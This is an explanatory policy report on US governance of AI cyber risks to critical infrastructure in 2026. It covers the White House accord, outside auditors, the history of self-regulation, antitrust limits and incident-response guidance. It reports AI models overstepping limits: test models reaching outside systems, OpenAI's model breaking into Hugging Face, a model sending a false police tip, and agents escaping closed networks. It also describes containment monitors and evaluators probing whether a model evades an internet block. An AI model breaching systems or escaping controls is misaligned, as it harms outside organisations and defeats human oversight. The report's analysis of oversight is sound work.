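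A flaw that someone outside government reports would be difficult to keep secret. The bank in the example can tell the maintainers itself, and two other organisations also know about the flaw. An agency could still exploit it during the weeks before a patch appears. The risk of longer secrecy is greater for flaws that the clearinghouse finds in its own searches, because no outsider knows about them. There is no public evidence that an agency has held back a flaw from GOLD EAGLE. A published rule that every confirmed flaw goes to its maker by a fixed date would give companies a stronger reason to trust it.

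### The cryptography statement of 2 December 2026

Some discoveries do not fit GOLD EAGLE's process. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. Cryptography is the mathematics used to keep messages and payments secret and to verify that software is genuine. A weakness in a cryptographic method can affect thousands of makers at once, and repairing it may mean replacing the method everywhere it is used.

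The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that the vulnerabilities posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But the agencies wanted faster upgrades because they expect criminals and foreign adversaries to gain access to similar AI. The Paypers (2026), a payments news site, reported that the statement did not name the affected systems or set a timetable. The administration was also bringing in cloud providers, chip makers and infrastructure operators.

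In separate guidance, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers as well as today's machines. Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. For systems that cannot change yet, the NSA suggested temporarily using larger versions of established methods.

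Days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods that some of the new post-quantum standards depend on. It had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the government. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some of these methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the agencies were referring to this research. The NSA had referred to several companies, and its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

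Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, publicly supported the guidance the same day. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, it's a big deal," according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. He said the company had been briefed but couldn't yet share all the details.

The joint assessment combined the developers' understanding of what their models had found with the agencies' knowledge of which government systems might be exposed. Companies that run much of the internet could also start preparing before attackers learned the details. However, everyone outside the briefing lacks those details. A hospital's security chief now knows that some unnamed form of cryptography is weaker than it was, but can't check the agencies' reassurance or decide which of the hospital's systems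 to upgrade first.

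## The September 2026 White House accord and self-regulation

The review of new models and the clearinghouse both deal with flaws in other people's software. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, deals with whether AI companies can control their own models. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems. The accord is a short text that commits each company to internal checks, an outside audit and oversight by its board. It has no legal force, so its effect depends largely on who the auditors are and what happens to a company that does very little. The nuclear and chemical industries faced the same questions decades ago, with quite different results.

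### Four layers of control

The table applies the accord's four layers to an invented case in which a company is testing a model on a copy of a hospital's network and wants to keep the model off the internet.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | Software blocks and records every attempt to reach the internet |
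| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | The team notices that an engineer switched off the block for an afternoon |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | The auditor looks for similar lapses that the team missed |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the people responsible for the other layers and make sure the company fixes problems | Directors ask why one engineer could remove the block alone |

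Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the accord's text. The controls have to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats during training and deployment. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

Business Standard points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. It also sets no level of risk at which a company must hold back a model, whereas the Seoul signatories had promised to set their own. All four layers concern a company's own models, and none gives a bank or a water utility early access to a model or help with repairs.

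### Who signed and what binds them

Six executives signed the accord: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), xAI had merged into SpaceX in February, which is why later statements list SpaceX instead.

Several people at the meeting did not sign. Hindustan Times names Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Amazon and Microsoft had both joined the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* in 2023. The new accord lacks these two large developers but adds Nvidia and xAI.

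Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law might make sense later and said they would carry them out in any case.

A public promise can still have legal consequences. As with the Commerce Department's privacy codes, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that falsely told its customers it had undergone an independent audit. It would be much harder to act against a company that hired a weak auditor, because the accord doesn't define what makes an auditor good.

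### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC; Emil Michael, defence undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The announcement included no timetable or list of powers. A day later, El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord.

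The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, beginning a 120-day term that ends on 12 February 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is responsible for a system through which AI companies would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The force also decided to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It is to cover cyber risks, including those to critical infrastructure; biological risks and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; and how to control models and who answers for them.

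No new laws or rules came up at the meeting. That same week, the force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter includes the question of whether the law should require such notices. For now, a company that reports late would be ignoring a warning from very senior officials but may not be breaking any federal rule.

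The choice of people for the task force drew criticism. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, although Trump had assigned the task force to deal with infrastructure operators. CISA is the agency that utilities and hospitals already know. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes careers mostly in law, business and investment, and none of the task force's four leaders comes from computer security.

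Clayton has relevant experience because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises company audits and a self-regulatory body for brokers, and the accord relies on similar methods. Cairncross has some responsibility for cyber policy, and CISA joined the cryptography statement in December. Clayton can ask an AI company for its audit report, but the force still needs people who can judge whether a technical control works and whether the auditor ran the right test.

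Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, objected that the force has no durable strategy backed by congressional authority. The force's term ends less than two weeks after the last of the accord's first deadlines, which supports her point.

### The dates agreed on 3 December

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, Clayton and other members of the force met the six companies and agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and CNA reports the wording, which is weaker for the last item.

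| Deadline | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim" |

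All five steps remain voluntary. The board meeting is the only step that the companies merely aim to take, and the only one in which anyone would review whether they had kept to the accord.

A company hires its auditor by the end of December but may not have standards for the auditor to check until a month later. Those standards are internal, so six companies could each write different ones. The auditor has no deadline, so the board committee could meet on 31 January without having seen any findings. An auditor could comment on the draft standards in the meantime, but it would then be auditing rules it had helped to write.

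The dates still improve on the September text, because an outsider can ask on 1 January whether each company has an auditor. The vague wording of the 2023 commitments made even simple questions of compliance hard to settle.

### Who can serve as outside auditor

The accord allows either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", and the two usually do different work. In the hospital example, an auditor would ask for records showing that the internet block was on during every test, while an evaluator would give the model a task and see whether it could get past the block. The auditor might approve a block that was always on but that a clever model could get past, and the evaluator might find that the block works without learning that engineers had switched it off the day before.

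Avani Desai, who heads the audit firm Schellman, thinks an assessment needs both kinds of expertise. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls the lack of any definition of a qualified or independent assessor a critical gap. An assessor may review controls it helped to design, or accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of assessors' work. The problem is real, although her firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from such rules.

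Two signatories had evaluators in place before the December meeting. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of the nonprofit METR had access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

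OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR again, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms answer some of Desai's concerns. An evaluator who works on site and has a right to publish is harder to mislead than one who receives a prepared set of documents. The comparison with bank examiners is weaker on who can end the arrangement. A bank cannot dismiss its examiner, who works for a regulator with legal powers, while Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators in and could presumably dismiss them. A published right to report helps, since the public would probably notice if METR left.

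It is also unclear whether these agreements meet the accord's terms. METR and the others mainly test models and study their behaviour, so checking whether an internal team keeps proper records may need a firm more like Desai's. There are also few auditors to choose from. METR works with both companies, which lets it compare them but also leaves two competitors depending on one nonprofit. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have to find auditors by the end of the year, and because Nvidia mostly sells chips, its auditor will need to decide what to check.

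### The plan for an industry regulator

A common body could decide who qualifies as an auditor. In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that is funded by the brokers it oversees and supervised by the SEC. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would pay for Hassabis's body, but most of its board would be independent experts. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States.

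The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the proposal, and Musk called it a good starting point. Amodei wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration also considered a similar independent regulator.

The government's role then ended. 李, relaying reporting by The Information in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

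The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would operate without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, explain how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and approve auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should also run tests itself, which would overlap with the work of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

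The field is small, and the reported candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. If she took the post, she would advise the body that decides whether METR qualifies to audit the body's founding companies.

Meta and most developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said a small group of AI companies should not set the rules for everyone. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may nevertheless allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation as part of the task force's work on the accord.

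### The free-rider problem

Self-regulation has an economic weakness even when companies mean well, because each company pays the full cost of its own precautions while its competitors share the benefit. Suppose that six AI companies can each spend $30 million a year on a demanding audit that makes a serious accident less likely. Since the public and Congress would blame the whole industry for an accident, one company's audit saves each of the six $10 million in expected losses.

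If all six companies pay, each gains $60 million and spends $30 million, which leaves it $30 million better off. If only five pay, the sixth gains $50 million and spends nothing, which is $20 million better than if it had paid. Every company has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, nobody commissions an audit and all six are worse off than if they had all paid. A penalty of more than $20 million for skipping the audit would make paying the better choice.

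Companies that never signed, such as Microsoft and Amazon, can free-ride because they also benefit if the accord makes customers trust American AI more. A signatory can free-ride less visibly by hiring an undemanding auditor for $2 million. It would still formally keep its promise, and customers could not easily tell its audit from a rigorous one.

The example leaves out some private benefits of an audit, which may win a company contracts or prevent an accident that would mostly hurt the company itself. The larger these benefits are, the less the industry needs a penalty. But these benefits were not enough to persuade every company in the two industries that tried self-regulation earlier.

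### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission criticised the plant's owner and the federal regulator, and called on the industry to set and police its own standards. By the end of the year, nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that ran a US nuclear plant joined. They had reason to fear each other's mistakes, because a second accident anywhere might have closed all their plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

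INPO visits each plant about every two years. Its teams combine permanent staff with experienced people from other operators, who know what a well-run control room looks like and take ideas back to their own plants. They watch the work for about two weeks and then grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The grades are not public, but the chief executives of the other operators see them at a yearly meeting, where a low grade is embarrassing.

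A poor INPO grade also costs an operator money, because the operators' mutual insurance company takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. The higher premium is the penalty in the free-rider example, and no one has to agree on a fine each time.

Rees concludes that INPO's ability to persuade plant owners depended on the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a plant. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without getting its owner to change much. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

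Safety indicators improved greatly over these years. By INPO's count, automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. The commission also tightened its rules during this period and operators gained experience, so INPO's work does not explain all of the improvement.

Nuclear operators also found it easier to cooperate than AI developers would. In the 1980s, most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so they could help a struggling plant in another state without losing customers. *Deep Water*, the 2011 report of the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling but warned that oil companies competed with each other and guarded their technology. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and if one sent an engineer to the other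 for two weeks, the engineer would learn trade secrets far more valuable than a nuclear plant's control-room routine. That is a reason to use evaluators such as METR instead of peers.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and public opinion turned against the whole industry. In 1988, the main US trade association for chemical makers adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Companies had to follow codes of practice, including on preventing pollution, moving chemicals safely and talking to people who lived near their plants.

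For more than a decade, each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. The programme did not require outside checks of these reports, and the association did not expel members that fell behind. A company could therefore use the programme's name while leaving the expensive parts to others.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked anyway. They followed about 3,600 US chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using a federal inventory in which plants report their toxic emissions. They weighted the emissions by toxicity. Because large plants pollute more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make than others, they compared each plant with what was normal for its size and type of business. They then checked whether members improved faster than non-members.

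Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also found that companies with higher emissions for their type of business were more likely to join, which suggests that some wanted the programme's reputation more than its discipline. The comparison has limits, because the two groups differed in other ways and non-members may have copied some of the programme's practices. Still, members' slower improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that peer pressure alone was enough.

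A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), had a similar result, estimating that members' plants emitted about 16 per cent more toxic pollution than comparable plants of non-members. But the same researchers' *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that the programme had reduced accidents by more than half. This may be because an explosion is public and expensive for the plant's owner, while a slow leak into the air attracts little attention. If AI companies respond in the same way, the accord may do more to prevent a dramatic break-in by a test model than to improve routine monitoring that no outsider sees.

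In the 2000s, the trade association began to require members to have their management systems certified by independent auditors, and to publish figures on members' performance. King and Lenox's data end before both changes, so their result does not apply to the later version of the programme. The accord is closer to that version than to the original because it has an outside audit from the start.

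| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care before certification | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every US operator | Members of the main trade association | Six companies |
| Who checks | The institute's staff and experts from other operators | The company itself | An auditor that the company hires |
| Who compares companies | The institute, with one grading scale | The association, from members' own reports | Nobody so far |
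| Cost of a poor result | Higher premiums and pressure from other chief executives | Very little | None in the text |
| Government power behind it | A regulator that can close a plant | Pollution laws, which did not enforce the programme's codes | No regulator that enforces the accord |

The last row needs some qualification, because AI developers know much less about what would get a model forced off the market than nuclear operators know about what would make their regulator close a plant. In June, the government forced Anthropic's models off the market but, by the company's account, gave no specific reasons, so a developer cannot tell which audit finding would lead to the same result.

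Without waiting for Congress, the proposed standards authority could follow the nuclear institute in grading every member on the same scale and showing the results to all of their boards. A serious financial penalty is harder to arrange, although insurers or large customers could use the grades when they set prices or choose suppliers. Steele (2026) sees a similar limit in the history of finance, and argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

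### Antitrust limits on joint standards

Competitors who agree on rules can also agree to restrict competition. US antitrust law treats a deal between rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. Courts are more lenient towards joint technical standards and weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. The legal protection for sharing information on cyber threats does not cover such standards.

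The Supreme Court rejected the safety argument in 1978, when the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1982, the court held a mechanical engineers' society liable because its officials had used its boiler safety code to suggest that a small company's new device was unsafe. One of those officials worked for a competitor of the company.

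A start-up that competes with Google could lose its market because of a system that its largest rivals designed. This would happen if banks bought only audited models and none of the auditors approved by the standards authority would take the start-up on. The start-up could sue, and the case would depend on whether the authority had open procedures, published criteria and a way to appeal. A 2004 law limits the damages that a standards body faces if it notifies the government in advance, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

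Hassabis suggested that his proposed body could coordinate a joint slowdown if safety research fell too far behind. That would be even riskier, because an antitrust lawyer would see an agreement between rivals to release fewer or later products as limiting output. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has warned of an AI cartel and wants any company that favours slowing down to do so alone, according to Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA*.

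Encouragement from the White House does not remove the antitrust risk. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that argued officials had known about and accepted their joint buying programme. Ferguson's FTC enforces antitrust law, so his place on the task force may reassure the signatories, but state attorneys general and competitors can also bring cases.

FINRA avoids much of the problem because Congress authorised it and the SEC has to approve its rules. Andrew Tuch, a law professor whom Le360 quotes, stresses that every text governing FINRA came from Congress or from a process the SEC supervised. An AI standards authority that Congress had not authorised could still publish test methods, a common form for incident reports and qualifications for auditors, as long as each company decided for itself when to release a model. Requiring every frontier developer to pass the tests,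 as Hassabis proposed, would need legislation.

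## Written guidance for developers and infrastructure operators

The September accord covers how AI companies control their own models. A hospital or power company has to look elsewhere for advice on what to do itself, mostly to voluntary guidance that US agencies, industry groups and researchers have published since November 2024. Common recommendations are to limit what an AI system can reach, have a person approve risky changes, test patches, and be able to keep working when computers fail. A small hospital can do much of this cheaply, but other recommendations assume a security team that it does not have. Most of the advice is based on the judgement of experienced people rather than on measurements of what works.

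### The homeland security framework of 2024

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its "Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure" on 14 November 2024. DHS developed it with its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas had set up at President Biden's direction. The board began with 22 members from technology companies, infrastructure operators, government, civil rights groups and universities, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public private sectors*. Federal News Network lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, and the mayor of Seattle among the members.

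AI developers and infrastructure operators worked on the same text, whereas only technology companies signed the White House commitments of 2023. But a large airline or oil company has far more security staff than a small-town water utility.

The framework covers three dangers: attackers who use AI, attackers who target AI systems, and AI that fails because of mistakes in its design or installation. It divides the work of preventing them among five groups. The examples below come from summaries by the law firms Alston & Bird and Morrison Foerster (2025).

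| Group | Examples of what DHS asked it to do |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Check the hardware and software they buy, scan for threats, and plan backups with customers that run critical services |
| AI developers | Look for dangerous capabilities, including cyber capabilities, and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure |
| Infrastructure operators | Keep people involved in decisions that could do serious harm, involve senior executives, and tell the public how they use AI |
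| Civil society | Help developers write practical standards, and inform the public and policymakers |
| Government | Fund responsible uses of AI in public services and avoid discriminatory ones |

Suppose a power company installs a model that recommends how to reroute electricity when a line fails. Under the framework, the developer tests the model in unusual conditions and gives the company enough information to judge the risk. The cloud provider arranges a backup so that the model stays available during a storm, and the company decides which recommendations an engineer must approve. Every duty in the framework is voluntary, so the company could not use it to force the developer to disclose a weakness.

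Mayorkas said that industry had been "intensely engaged" in the drafting and that all 23 people then on the board supported the result. He said he expected the members to follow the guidelines themselves and persuade other organisations to do the same, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*.

About ten weeks later, in January 2025, the new administration removed the members of every DHS advisory committee, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The department then abolished the board effective 7 March, according to its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

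Mayorkas had predicted that the framework "will endure" whatever happened to the board. Companies could still follow it, but the people he had counted on to spread it no longer had a shared forum or the support of a government department. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework had been in a stronger position at the same age because Congress had acted within a year of its publication to give NIST a permanent role in maintaining it.

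### The 2025 playbook for sharing incidents

The framework encouraged cloud providers to report suspicious activity through existing channels such as ISACs, but these may not have suited AI as well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in 2024 that companies had well-established ways to share information on cyber threats but nothing comparable for AI. Companies did not know what counted as an AI incident or which incidents to report.

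CISA gave a partial answer on 14 January 2025, when it published the "JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook". JCDC is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies and other governments. The partners prepared for the playbook with two exercises in 2024, one of which simulated an incident in financial services. The playbook is a guide to voluntary reporting, with checklists of what to include and an explanation of how CISA will use the information.

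If criminals tampered with the model a bank uses to spot fraud, the bank would describe to CISA the affected system, how staff noticed the problem and what the attackers seemed to have done. CISA could then warn other banks that use the same model. The playbook suits cases like this, where someone has attacked the AI system. It is much less useful when a model that nobody has attacked breaks into another organisation's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

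### The key practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA addressed that second problem in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. NIST contributed through its AI testing centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. An agent is an AI system that can act by itself, for example by running programs or sending messages. The agencies add that the practices may also help companies that only use such agents.

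The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. If an attacker plants a hidden command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is an ordinary cyberattack. It is a control incident if a developer asks an agent to solve an exercise on a closed network and the agent finds a way out and enters a hospital's server. If staff find the way out before the agent uses it, that is a near-miss, which the agencies also want to hear about.

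The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The technical measures in the first four stages are essentially to give an agent only the access its task requires, use monitors it cannot tamper with, be able to stop it at once, and prove that the containment works before restarting it. Senior leaders should also accept the risk before a training run or test begins.

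The reporting stage matters most to outsiders, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes its three practices:

- **Affected parties.** The developer notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to another target. It shares timelines and transcripts with the people who have to clean up.
- **Government.** The developer first meets its legal duties, such as reporting a cyber incident to CISA. It can then voluntarily tell NIST's and the NSA's AI centres about control incidents and near-misses, with an explanation of why the agent acted as it did.
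- **The public.** The developer publishes details where appropriate and "as early as feasible", in the wording given by The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

In the hospital example, suppose the agent reached the hospital through a small billing company's server. The billing company should get a notice too, even though the agent took nothing from it, because it may still have a weakness that an attacker could use.

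TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the agencies wrote for the wrong audience. It counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. They needed to know how to spot an intruding agent and which records to keep. Mitiga sells services of this kind, but the agencies' document does have this gap, since its advice on victims is mostly about what developers should tell them.

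The same article reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach, and that Anthropic did not notice for 72 days that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. If the hospital deleted its network records after 60 days and the developer's notice arrived on day 84, the hospital could no longer check for itself which files the agent opened and would have to trust the developer's transcript. These delays show that notice given "as early as feasible" could still come quite late when a developer has not noticed the incident. They began before the agencies published their advice, so they are not evidence that developers have ignored it.

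More than 400 people attended the NIST workshop in May that preceded the practices. NIST now plans to revise its main guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part of the revision would cover cyberattacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part could help hospitals and utilities more than the October text does, because they are more likely to have a faulty AI agent than to train an agent themselves.

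Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and the definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. The agencies say the text is not legal guidance, but the prediction is plausible because insurers and regulators made the NIST framework, which is also voluntary, hard for some companies to avoid.

### Advice from the operators themselves

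Infrastructure companies have also organised without a government convening them. Nine companies, including Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison and Southern Company, founded the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. By September 2026 it had nearly 50 members, according to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*. On 25 November, chief executives from six more sectors joined, including health care and food.

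The alliance published its guidance, "The Warning Before the Wave", the same day, a week after the series of large technology outages. Geller (2026), in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*, reports that it presented those outages as a preview of a chaotic future. Its press release, carried by Business News This Week, puts four questions to executives:

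1. Which services must the company protect first?
2. How quickly can it act when someone finds a serious weakness?
3. Has it proved through real tests that it can recover?
4. Who is responsible for the risks that remain?

A water company might decide that safe drinking water comes first and online billing last. If a researcher then reports a flaw in the software that controls its chlorine pumps, the company disconnects them from the internet the same day, a temporary protection of the kind the alliance recommends. It tries the patch at one pumping station and installs it at the others only if that station runs normally for a week. The third question is whether staff have ever restored the control system from a backup, since a recovery plan may fail the first time they use it.

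Government advice from earlier in the year put more weight on speed. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged leaders to patch faster, cut unnecessary connections, replace unsupported systems and test their response plans, as summarised in National Law Review's *Five Eyes Issue “Call to Action” to Protect Against AI Cyber Threats*. The alliance agrees about old systems but stresses careful testing and gradual installation. A company can follow both sets of advice as long as it has a temporary protection that works. If the chlorine pumps cannot run without an internet connection, it has to choose between speed and testing.

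CISA's CI Fortify initiative goes further, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. It asks operators to plan for losing the internet, telephones and suppliers, and to restore damaged systems while cut off, by hand if necessary. Companies that adopt AI for defence will lose access to any model that runs in a developer's data centre as soon as they disconnect, so their emergency plans have to work without it.

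The alliance's text comes from people who run infrastructure, so operators are more likely to be able to follow it. The members that T&D World names are large companies, though the alliance says it wants small ones too. When the alliance started, Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health care industry's ISAC, warned that bypassing existing groups "would risk confusion for operators" (Health-ISAC's *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). The alliance says it keeps in touch with the ISACs. But a hospital where one person does all the cybersecurity work still has another set of recommendations to read, alongside those from CISA, NIST and its ISAC.

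### OpenAI's blueprint and the Carnegie report

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, proposes that governments turn some of this advice into law. Governments would require AI developers, the services that host models, the companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. The paper calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. It draws on OpenAI's investigation of how its own models broke into Hugging Face.

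OpenAI has a commercial interest in governments and utilities buying AI for defence, but it is asking for rules that would bind it. The effect on users would depend on the details of those rules. For example, a law requiring a rural hospital to secure its systems would not give the hospital the money to replace a scanner whose software no longer gets patches. OpenAI acknowledges the wider problem by listing underfunded maintenance among the weaknesses that have persisted for decades.

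In *Load-Bearing*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) examine the risks operators take on when they adopt AI themselves. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still struggle with. They write that a failure in a bank's AI may send a customer a needless fraud alert, while a failure in a utility's AI-enabled control system may cut off power. They want operators and governments to build in safeguards now because changes will cost much more once AI is part of daily operations.

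They also point out that as AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. This matters for the advice to keep a manual fallback, because a water utility can write down how to run its pumps by hand but in ten years may employ nobody who has done it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published jointly with American and other agencies, sets out four principles for using AI in industrial control systems. The first is to understand the particular risks of AI in such systems. Under the guidance, according to Utility Dive, operators should test AI before using it, let it take potentially dangerous actions only under human oversight, and make sure that critical operations continue if it fails.

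### A rural hospital and a large bank

The same advice can work out differently for different organisations. In an invented example, a rural hospital has 25 beds and two computer technicians, who also repair printers, while a large bank has 250 people working on security. Both start using a cyber-capable model to search their own systems for flaws and suggest fixes.

| Advice | Rural hospital | Large bank |
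|---|---|---|
| Limit the model's access | A technician creates an account that can read settings but not change them | The same, with separate accounts for each department |
| Have a person approve changes | One technician approves each repair | A team reviews changes every day |
| Test patches first | They try each patch on a spare computer overnight | It tests on a copy of its network, then installs in stages |
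| Keep a manual fallback | Nurses practise with paper charts and printed medication lists | Staff can handle some urgent payments by hand, but most need a second computer system |
| Watch the systems day and night | Not with two technicians | It already has a team on duty |
| Check what the model finds | A few hours a week | A dedicated team |
| Hire outsiders to test the defences | Only with a grant or a shared contract | Every year |
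| Replace outdated equipment | When the budget allows, perhaps years later | Over two or three years, starting with the riskiest systems |

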